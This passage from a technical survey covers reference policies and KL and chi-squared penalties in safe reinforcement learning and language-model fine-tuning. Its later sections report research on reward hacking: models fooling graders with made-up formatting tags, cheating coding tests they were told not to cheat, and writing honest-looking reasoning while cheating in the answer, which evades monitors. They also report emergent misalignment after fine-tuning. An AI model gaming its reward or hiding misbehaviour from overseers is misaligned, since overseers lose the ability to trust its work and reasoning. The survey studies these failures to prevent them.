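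The existing page may be far worse than the best alternative, and the company doesn't need to know the page's average reward in advance. The company loses extra reward of order K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of alternatives, so halving α doubles the extra loss. A simpler plan, which builds up a large reserve before experimenting freely, multiplies the ordinary loss from learning by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than their additive loss in the worst case. The extra loss can be higher when the existing page is poor, because each round spent on it loses more reward.

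This rule has an important weakness as a safety limit because it allows long runs of bad rounds. After 1,000 rounds with the existing page, the reserve is 50, enough for 111 worthless rounds in a row. A company might accept such a run if it only lost revenue, but a hospital could not accept one that injured patients. The limit is also relative to the existing page, so if that page already harms visitors, the rule does nothing to reduce the harm.

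Later versions are stricter. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every round to meet the minimum, so the learner cannot use earlier good rounds to justify a very bad one. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the minimum to the total reward actually received, which also protects against bad luck. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to tasks in which actions affect later situations. In these tasks, a fair comparison with the reference policy is harder to define because the policy's reward up to a given moment can differ greatly from its long-run average.

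### Copying the reference policy where data are scarce

Sometimes a learner cannot experiment and has only records of what the reference policy did. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed SPIBB for this case. The method counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the reference policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

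Suppose the threshold is 10. B has the higher estimate of the two well-recorded actions, and C appears to be the worst of the three.

| Action | Times recorded | Reference policy | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

SPIBB keeps the probability of action C at 0.2 because three records are too few to judge the action. The looser variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This helps when the reference policy is permissive, because SPIBB would copy its rare harmful actions. The variant lacks the formal guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than SPIBB in their experiments. Neither version can adopt an action that the reference policy never takes, so neither can correct a blind reference policy.

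The new policy is guaranteed, with high probability, to earn at least the reference policy's reward minus a tolerance ζ. This guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so it holds even if that policy is poor. The main term in ζ is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so halving that term takes four times as many records per action. A higher threshold also makes the new policy copy more of the reference policy, which slows improvement.

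The formula requires far more data than anyone would normally collect. One test task was a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95. Reducing the main term to a tenth of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence, would take about 33 million records of each move in each square. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because it gave the best compromise. At such low thresholds, the evidence for safety comes from experiments instead of the theorem. That evidence is encouraging because SPIBB did better than earlier methods in both safety and average reward on randomly generated tasks.

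### Learning from a guide that does not know the task

A guide can be useful even if it is trained without the reward for the learner's task. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) first train such a guide in a controlled environment where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns to stay within a cost limit and earns a reward for moving far at each step, so that it explores instead of standing still.

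When the real task begins, the guide collects the first data safely. A second policy, the student, then learns the task. As in Residual Policy Gradient, the student's reward includes a term that favours actions the reference policy is likely to take. Here the term is β·log π₀(a|s), where π₀ is the guide. The penalty strength β rises while the student's expected cost exceeds the safety limit and falls once the cost is within it. The student therefore imitates the guide most when the student is unsafe, and can concentrate on the task as it becomes safer. The drawback is that an unsafe student spends time imitating a policy that was not trained to do the task. Even so, students solved the task faster with this guide than with a more naive one, and the method prevented almost all safety violations on the real task.

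The guide can be completely wrong about the goal, but it must observe everything that affects safety. Yang and colleagues assume that if the guide observes the same thing in two situations, every action has the same future cost in both, whichever policy is used afterwards. A guide that observes only its own position and an obstacle's can keep a safe distance from the obstacle without any information about the student's goal. If the student's robot carries a heavy load that the guide cannot observe, the robot will take longer to stop, and the guide's usual distance may be too short.

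## Penalising drift from the reference in fine-tuning and setting the strength

Yang and colleagues used a term in the reward to keep their student close to its guide. Engineers do much the same when they fine-tune a trained language model, which means training it further. The reference policy is usually the model before fine-tuning, and the penalty strength β determines how much of its behaviour the fine-tuned model keeps, including its mistakes.

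### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single decision, such as which reply to give to a prompt, and let r(a) be the reward for action a. The learner maximises

E[r(a)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where the average E is over the learner's own actions. Now multiply each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r(a)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to one:

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

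Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β·ln Z + β·ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)]. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The learner cannot change the first term. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a sequence of decisions, with r(a) replaced by the best achievable future reward, net of later penalties.

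The formula multiplies the odds of one action over another by exp(difference in reward/β). Those odds rise by a factor of 2.7 if the first action earns β more reward than the second, and by a factor of 148 if it earns 5β more.

### The price of a wrong reference policy

Suppose the reward is right and the reference policy gives the best action a probability of p. A policy that always took this action would have a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so its penalised score would be the best reward minus β·ln(1/p). The policy π* scores at least as well. Its reward is also at least as high as its score, because the penalty is never negative. The reward lost by staying near the reference policy is therefore at most

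β·ln(1/p)

This is 2.3β when p is 0.1 and 9.2β when p is 0.0001. Making the best action a thousand times rarer only quadruples the limit. The actual loss is often much smaller, as in this example with two actions that earn 1 and 0:

| β | Limit, p = 0.1 | Actual loss, p = 0.1 | Limit, p = 0.0001 | Actual loss, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 4.61 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 1.84 | 0.985 |
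| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.0004 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | below 0.0001 | 0.46 | below 0.0001 |

The loss cannot exceed 1 here, so limits above 1 are uninformative. The change from failure to success is abrupt. The better action reaches a probability of one half at a β of 0.46 when p is 0.1, and at 0.11 when p is 0.0001. If p is zero, no β is small enough for the better action to reach that probability.

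Any particular long reply is extremely improbable. A reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of one half, has a ln(1/p) of 69. But a policy could draw replies from the reference policy and keep only those that earn the top reward, so p can also be the combined probability of all such replies. A language model that can phrase a good answer in millions of ways may therefore incur a very small penalty.

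### When the reward contains an exploit

The limit on the penalty's strength relies on the reward being right. Suppose instead that the reward is a flawed proxy and that a model can give three replies: a slow reply that is harmless but not very useful, a good reply that the designers want, and an exploit that scores highly on the proxy reward but does serious harm.

| | Slow | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
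| Proxy reward | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| True reward | 0.2 | 1 | −10 |
| Reference policy's probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The reweighting formula gives the learner's final policy for each β. The last two rows change the reference policy.

| | Slow | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.281 | 0.269 |
| β = 1 | 0.799 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.366 | 0.302 |
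| β = 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.344 | 0.026 | 0.521 | 0.213 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.375 | 0.562 | 1.51 | −5.24 |
| β = 0.2, exploit cut to 0.00001 | 0.140 | 0.848 | 0.013 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.2, good cut to 0.0001 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.890 | 1.80 | −8.87 |

At a β of 1, the learner improves slightly on the reference policy. At 0.5 it is already reward hacking, because the proxy reward has nearly doubled while the true reward has fallen below the reference policy's. The best β is about 0.9, which adds only 0.03 to the true reward.

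The harm comes from the reference policy giving the exploit too much probability. Cutting that probability a hundredfold and giving the difference to the good reply raises the true reward at β = 0.2 from −5.24 to 0.75. But at β = 0.1 the fine-tuned policy goes back to producing the exploit, 69% of the time, and the true reward falls to −6.6. This happens because halving β squares the factor by which the exploit gains on the good reply, from 148 to about 22,000. Filtering harmful behaviour out of a reference policy therefore allows a somewhat weaker penalty, but every β would be safe only if the reference policy gave that behaviour zero probability.

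Blindness can make an exploit worse. In the last row, most of the good reply's probability has gone to the slow reply, while the exploit is as rare as it was at the start. The exploit still takes 89%, because the good reply, its only strong competitor, has almost disappeared. Designers who make a reference policy more cautious by removing unusual behaviour run this risk, since they may remove the unusual good actions and leave a rare exploit behind.

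An inefficient reference policy does much less damage. If the exploit did not exist and the reference policy gave the good reply a probability of 0.1, the learner would choose that reply 86% of the time at β = 0.2, and more often with a weaker penalty.

The effect of miscalibration depends on how confident the reference policy is. Suppose the best steering angle is 10 degrees, the reward is minus the squared error, and the reference policy's angles follow a bell curve centred on 4 degrees. With β at 1 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the learner's average angle is 9.3 degrees. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 degrees, the average is 6.0 degrees, because the penalty for moving away from a narrower curve is much higher.

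The amount of drift does not reliably indicate harm. The policy at β = 0.5 is reward hacking after moving only 0.29 nats from its reference policy, while the policy in the fifth row has moved 1.64 nats and nearly tripled its true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about training on automatically checked answers, where a KL penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. A chi-squared penalty, the subject of the next section, penalises raising a tiny probability far more than a KL penalty does.

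### Is the penalty only a way of stopping early?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested KL penalties with a synthetic true reward. They let a reward model with six billion parameters take the place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then trained a language model on the smaller ones. The true reward first rose and then fell as the language model drifted. It closely followed the curve

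R = d·(a − c·ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and c depend on the smaller reward model. The peak is at ln d = a/c − 1.

At a given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with any penalty or none. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on this curve, an effect Gao and colleagues described as "akin to early stopping". The penalty even widened the gap between proxy and true reward, so they set it to zero in their other experiments. If this held generally, an engineer could leave out the penalty and stop training at the right moment.

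The reweighting formula suggests why stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. If a learner with no penalty raises the log-probability of each action at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward, its policy after time t is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(t·r(a)). This is exactly the best policy under a penalty of β = 1/t. In the three-reply example, stopping at time 2 gives the same amount of reward hacking as a β of 0.5. Neural networks follow this path only approximately, because an update that changes the probability of one reply also changes the probabilities of others.

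Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the model from its recent versions, which slowed the drift even without a penalty.

Later evidence goes against the objection. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped every run early and tuned the strength of each penalty separately. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's reply to a standard one, for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

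| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Even with early stopping in every run, the KL penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points. The gradient penalty, which uses no reference policy, did better. It discourages the learner from parameter settings where a small change would sharply alter the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks.

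The benefit depends on how easily the learner can exploit the reward. In the same study, models learned to solve school mathematics problems. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a small language model graded the answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty ended at 1.9%, down from 37.5% before training. With the penalty it reached 55.5%. Without a penalty, the models that Ackermann and colleagues examined had learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

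*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this explanation. With an ordinary reward model, a KL penalty gave much better policies. After the researchers retrained the reward model to give low estimates for unfamiliar replies, the penalty became unnecessary. A penalty seems to compensate for rewards that are too high far from the reference policy, so correcting those rewards removes most of the need for it.

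A penalty can also change the outcome of training on a noisy checker. In the analysis of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a learner without a penalty ends up with either all right answers or all wrong ones, depending on whether the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With any penalty, the learner settles between these extremes. Suppose 40% of the reference policy's answers are wrong and β is 0.25. By the reweighting formula, if the checker accepts right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones, 8% of the learner's answers are still wrong. If it accepts them 10 points less often, 50% are wrong, compared with 100% without a penalty. The penalty thus protects against a bad checker, but it also keeps some of the reference policy's mistakes when the checker is good.

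### Penalties against emergent misalignment

A reference policy can also preserve good behaviour that the training data would destroy. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as code with hidden security holes, tends to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face this problem because they may not be able to tell from the data what a model will learn.

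Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty towards the original, safety-trained model. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. The model learned by copying these examples, so the reweighting formula does not apply exactly, but β still sets the balance between fitting the new data and staying close to the original model. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from a single training run.

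| β | Code: general | Code: same domain | Medical: general | Medical: same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

Kaczér and colleagues wanted to suppress the general harm while still letting the model learn the task, even a mildly harmful one, since a customer may have a legitimate use for it. On the code data, a weak penalty achieved both almost perfectly. On the medical data, a β of 0.03 roughly halved the general harm without reducing how much of the task the model learned, but removing more than 90% of the harm also removed almost a third of that learning. At a β of 0.1, the penalty cut general harm by about 90% on all four datasets. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the reductions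 ranged from 86% to 100%.

The early-stopping objection applies here too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment altogether and kept more than 90% of the task performance. This worked for code, where the general harm appeared after the model had learned the task, but not for medical advice, where the harm appeared as the model learned the task. The KL penalty had the same difficulty with medical data, although a moderate penalty still achieved a useful compromise. Adversarial prompts could still bring back some of the misalignment in the early-stopped models.

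The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols. With a β of 0.1, the model scored between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. But the penalty did no harm when the task was to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. A low starting score is therefore not enough to predict that the penalty will block learning. One plausible difference is that the arithmetic task contradicts something the original model predicts with high confidence, whereas Faroese mostly adds to what it has learned.

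In a reinforcement learning test on mathematics problems, accuracy after training fell steadily as the penalty strength β increased. The model scored 66.3% before training and 90.7% after training without a penalty. With a penalty, it scored 87.7% at a β of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, so the strongest penalty left it slightly less accurate than before training.

Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing a small amount of safe data into the training set, choosing examples that a misaligned model found much harder to predict than an aligned one. Adding 5% of such data reduced general harm by an average of 94% in the smaller model without interfering with the arithmetic task. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a little further training without the penalty brought the misalignment back. A company that applies the penalty in one round of training would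 therefore have to apply it in the next round too.

### Small penalties and hidden hacks

A weak penalty may do little to stop a model from learning an exploit that it already has a fair chance of finding. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four language models on programming problems whose automatic tests the models could cheat. They described the cheats in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

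The penalty formula makes this unsurprising. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, which at a β of 0.02 offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 200 nats. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile even if the reference policy did it with a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. This figure is only a rough guide, because the algorithm rescales rewards and spreads the penalty over the tokens of a reply, but the penalty was clearly far too weak to outweigh the reward for cheating.

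The penalty also unexpectedly made the models' written reasoning less reliable. Developers read this reasoning, which the models produce before they answer, for signs of misbehaviour. In *Preliminary Investigation* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared runs with a β of 0.02 and runs without a penalty. In three pairs of runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty consistently made the reasoning a worse match for what the model did. The model would describe an honest attempt at the problem and then cheat. In a second model, the share of such mismatches rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

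The researchers attribute the mismatch between reasoning and answer to the penalty, which applies to every departure from the reference policy, including departures in the reasoning. If the model can cheat without first writing about it, reasoning about the cheat increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The model therefore does best by reasoning like the honest reference policy and cheating in the answer. Applying the penalty only to the answer roughly halved the mismatch. Adding a small second penalty for mismatched reasoning almost eliminated it, although UK AISI warns that models might learn to exploit such a penalty.

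Removing the penalty also had a drawback. Models that cheated openly later showed about three times as much misalignment in other tests. The researchers suggest that hidden cheating may be closer to memorising a trick, which would spread less to other behaviour.

### Setting β in practice

A value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Studies also weigh the penalty against different quantities. When Kaczér and colleagues train a model to copy examples, β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error in predicting the next token, so a β of 0.1 there is not comparable with a β of 0.1 in reinforcement learning.

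Early work avoided this problem by fixing the KL divergence instead. Lambert describes the controller in the first study that trained language models on human preferences, which works like a thermostat:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1·e)

If the model has drifted beyond the target, β rises by up to 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same distance from the reference policy, which makes them easier to compare. But the designer still has to choose the target, and the three-reply example shows that a distance that is safe with one reference policy can be harmful with another.

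Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in one widely used open-source training program, or to no penalty. UK AISI lists Kimi among the open models trained with such a penalty, which conflicts with Lambert's account of Kimi K3. The companies with the most capable closed models do not publish these details.

Lambert gives another reason for the change. Language models now often work through twenty or more rounds of actions with software tools, and the copy that generates the training data can start to differ from the copy being updated. Training then tends to fail because of this difference before distance from the original model becomes a problem. Newer methods therefore ignore the training signal from any token on which the two copies disagree too much. This can keep training stable, but it does nothing to preserve the original model's behaviour.

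A KL penalty sometimes also stabilises training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, a reward of 1 would offset the penalty on 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty barely affects which policy is best. It probably helped by steadying the updates during training.

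To choose a β that prevents reward hacking, the designer needs some measurement of true reward. A practical method is to train at several strengths, have people or a more reliable judge score a sample of replies from each, and keep the strength with the best score. The proxy reward cannot replace this check. In the three-reply example, it rises with every reduction in β, from 0.37 to 1.51, while the true reward collapses. If the designer cannot find a β that both improves on the reference policy and keeps exploits rare, there is reason to change the reference policy.

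### What regret theory measures

Recent theory gives encouraging results on how quickly a learner can find the best penalised policy. Regret here means the total shortfall in the penalised objective, not in reward alone. The derivation above shows that a policy's shortfall in one round is exactly β·KL(π‖π*).

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied bandit problems with K options. They found two regimes, depending on whether β is above or below √(K/T), where T is the number of rounds. With ten options and 100,000 rounds, the boundary is at 0.01. Ignoring smaller factors, the regret is at most of order

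(K/β)·log²T with a stronger penalty, and √(KT·log T) with a weaker one

The logarithmic regret grows far more slowly as rounds accumulate. A strong penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the estimated rewards, so small estimation errors matter little. If every estimate is within e of the truth, and e is well below β, the shortfall is at most about e²/(2β). Without a penalty, the same error can make the learner switch entirely to an inferior option.

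But a learner can have low regret on this objective and still earn little reward. Suppose one option earns 1 and the other 0, and the reference policy chooses the better one only 1% of the time. With β at 5, a learner that always follows the reference policy has a penalised regret of about 0.001 per round, even though its reward is 0.99 per round below the best. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that in tasks with many steps, the reference policy's penalised regret is at most H³/(8β), where H is the effective number of steps and each step earns between 0 and 1. With a strong enough penalty, a learner can therefore be close to optimal on the penalised objective without collecting any data.

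*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) splits the difference in reward between the penalised optimum and a learned policy π into two parts:

(penalised shortfall of π) + β·[KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π*‖π₀)]

The second part can be large and positive when the learner drifts further from the reference than π* does without gaining enough reward to make up for it. Even if both parts are zero, the learner only matches π*, which may fall short of the best policy by up to β·ln(1/p) in every round. The total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, like the loss from the wrong assumptions in Lee, Rantzer and Matni's controller. More data will not reduce this shortfall while β and the reference policy stay fixed.

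The choice of yardstick also explains a result that might seem to make blind reference policies harmless. Liu shows that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the penalised optimum is of order

K·H³/(ε·max(ε, β))

where K now counts every combination of situation and action. The reference policy does not appear in this formula, and it can give some actions an arbitrarily small probability. The formula leaves it out because the penalised optimum is just as reluctant to take those actions as the learner is. If the goal is to come within ε of the best policy without a penalty, β has to shrink along with ε. The fast rate then disappears, and halving the error takes four times as much data, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

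Hong and colleagues allow the learner's reward model to be misspecified, but not the reference policy. Their learner estimates rewards with a family of functions that may be too simple to fit the truth, and its regret includes a term for the resulting error. The algorithm must be given a limit on that error in advance. They still measure regret against the best penalised policy for the true reward, so any good action that the reference policy neglects is missing from that comparison too.

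These results also assume that the learner observes the true reward, apart from random noise. In the three-reply example, a perfect learner at β = 0.2 has zero penalised regret on its proxy reward but earns a true reward of −5.24.

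## Choosing which distance from the reference to penalise

The KL penalty failed in the three-reply example because it was very small even when a rare exploit became common. A reference policy limits harm only as well as the chosen measure of distance from it does. Choosing a measure means deciding how steeply the penalty should rise as a rare event becomes more frequent, and whether to compare the two policies' actions or the situations those actions lead to.

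### How far a learner can raise a rare event

Suppose a harmful event has probability q under the reference policy and p under the learner. If we record only whether the event happened, the two policies can't look further apart than they really are, so

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The learner can make the two sides equal by scaling up every way of causing the event by one factor and scaling down everything else by another. With a KL budget of B nats, the highest p it can reach is therefore the one that makes the right-hand side equal to B. The same argument for the chi-squared divergence gives χ² ≥ (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)], so a budget of B allows at most

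p = q + √(B·q·(1 − q))

| Probability under the reference policy | KL budget 1 | KL budget 4.6 | KL budget 10 | Chi-squared budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 75% | 100% | 32% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 38% | 76% | 1.0% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 25% | 52% | 0.03% |

A divergence of one nat from the reference is enough to raise the probability of an accident from one in a million to almost one in ten. Divergence also adds up over a run, so a learner that drifts by only 0.01 nats per step has drifted by 10 nats after 1,000 steps. That could raise the probability of an accident during the run from one in a million to 76%.

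KL and chi-squared budgets have different units, so a fair comparison should set each one just large enough to allow the same useful change. Always taking an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, or a chi-squared divergence of 99. With budgets of that size, a learner can raise the probability of an event that is one-in-a-million under the reference policy to 38% under the KL budget, but only to 1% under the chi-squared budget.

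The ratio of the KL limit to the chi-squared limit grows as the event becomes rarer. The KL limit is at most (B + ln 2)/ln(1/q), which depends on q only through its logarithm. Making an event a thousand times rarer in the reference policy lowers the KL limit from 38% to 25%, but lowers the chi-squared limit about thirtyfold. Removing harmful behaviour from a reference policy therefore achieves much more under a chi-squared penalty.

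The drawback is that a chi-squared penalty penalises rare actions as heavily when they are good as when they are bad. Always taking an action with a reference probability of one in ten thousand gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. A blind reference policy is therefore a more serious problem with chi-squared than with KL.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

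Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation to connect the chi-squared divergence to reward hacking. By their definition, a proxy reward must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

To compare the two rewards, subtract the reference policy's average from each and divide by its standard deviation under the reference policy. Let G be a policy's gain over the reference policy in the proxy reward, measured in these units, and let G* be its gain in the true reward. The combination (proxy − ρ·true) has a variance of 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in any reward is at most that reward's standard deviation times √χ². Therefore G − ρG* ≤ √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), which rearranges to

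G* ≥ (1/ρ)·[G − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

Here χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Maximising it is the same as maximising the proxy reward minus β·√χ², with

β = σ·√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and β is now the price of one unit of √χ² instead of one nat. A closer correlation allows a weaker penalty.

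In the three-reply example, σ is 0.245 and ρ is 0.40, so β is 0.225. The best policy then gives the good reply 97.7% of the time and the exploit 2.3%. Its true reward is 0.74, compared with 0.27 for the reference policy and 0.30 under the best possible KL penalty. The inequality guarantees a true reward of at least 0.52. The exploit is still 23 times as common as under the reference policy, so a designer who can't accept any serious harm would need a different method.

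For a learned reward, the prediction error gives a lower bound on the correlation. If the average squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is 10% of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 0.9. The penalty can still be substantial, since √(1 − ρ²) is 0.44 when ρ is 0.9.

The inequality protects against reward hacking but does not guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy would raise both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. In these tasks, a learner that maximised the right-hand side exactly would do at least as well as the reference policy but might not improve on it.

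### Why small changes in actions are not always safe

Penalties in language model training usually compare action probabilities, which are easy to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average difference in action probabilities can give a similar guarantee, whichever standard divergence and scaling the designer chooses.

Their proof uses a task in which the reference policy spends part of its time in situations where the proxy and the true reward agree and actions make no difference. When the correlation is 0.5, it spends three quarters of its time there. It splits the rest equally between a good situation and a bad one, and the proxy wrongly gives the bad one the higher reward. When γ is 0.99, the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from the good situation to the bad one, and it cannot return.

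A learner that slips with probability 2% has an average KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats per step, but it spends two thirds of the remaining time in the bad situation instead of half. Its proxy reward rises by 0.083 and its true reward falls by the same amount, so it scores higher than the reference policy under the penalised objective for any β below about 250. With a higher β, the same failure occurs if the discount factor is closer to one. An occupancy penalty would reflect the change in how the learner divides its time between situations.

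For a language model that gives a single reply to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical. The KL versions are still identical even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ as models have longer conversations and use tools.

Occupancy measures are harder to work with because no formula gives them directly. The researchers' algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's situations and actions from the reference policy's. With equal numbers of examples from each, an ideal classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two occupancy measures. At each step, ORPO subtracts a penalty proportional to this ratio from the reward.

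Two adjustments keep training stable but weaken the link with the theory. The program caps the penalty at any single step, so beyond some point a rarer event receives no larger penalty. When it estimates the overall chi-squared divergence, it also discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end. An engineer could not rely on that estimate to detect a rare harm, because the estimate might omit a harm whose probability the learner had raised to just under 1%.

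### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on the traffic simulator and four other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. In glucose control, the true reward measures a diabetic patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritises the price of insulin. In the language model task, a small reward model supplies the proxy reward and a larger one supplies the true reward. In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

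None of the reference policies was very crude. Three were trained to imitate, respectively, a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller with expert-tuned settings, and pandemic strategies that included some real governments' policies. The language model had already learned from examples of good replies. For the tomato task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time. The resulting policy was only mildly inefficient, and a designer without the true reward could not have built it. The results therefore provide little evidence about reference policies with large errors.

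The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. The occupancy penalties compare both situations and actions.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.57 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
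| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control and the pandemic, penalising action differences gave essentially no gain over the reference policy. Switching to an occupancy penalty made by far the largest difference in glucose control, where small reductions in each insulin dose eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In traffic, even the action penalties achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic, the learner stayed close to its reference policy under either kind of penalty, and the occupancy chi-squared penalty gained only about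 a ninth as much as training on the true reward.

The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less in these scores, but chi-squared made the language model much more reliable. In a separate comparison against the reference policy's replies, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had learned to exploit the reward. The chi-squared penalty also improved on the reference policy over a hundredfold range of strengths. Of the nine strengths tested for the KL penalty, only two gave an improvement, and those were about a factor of three apart.

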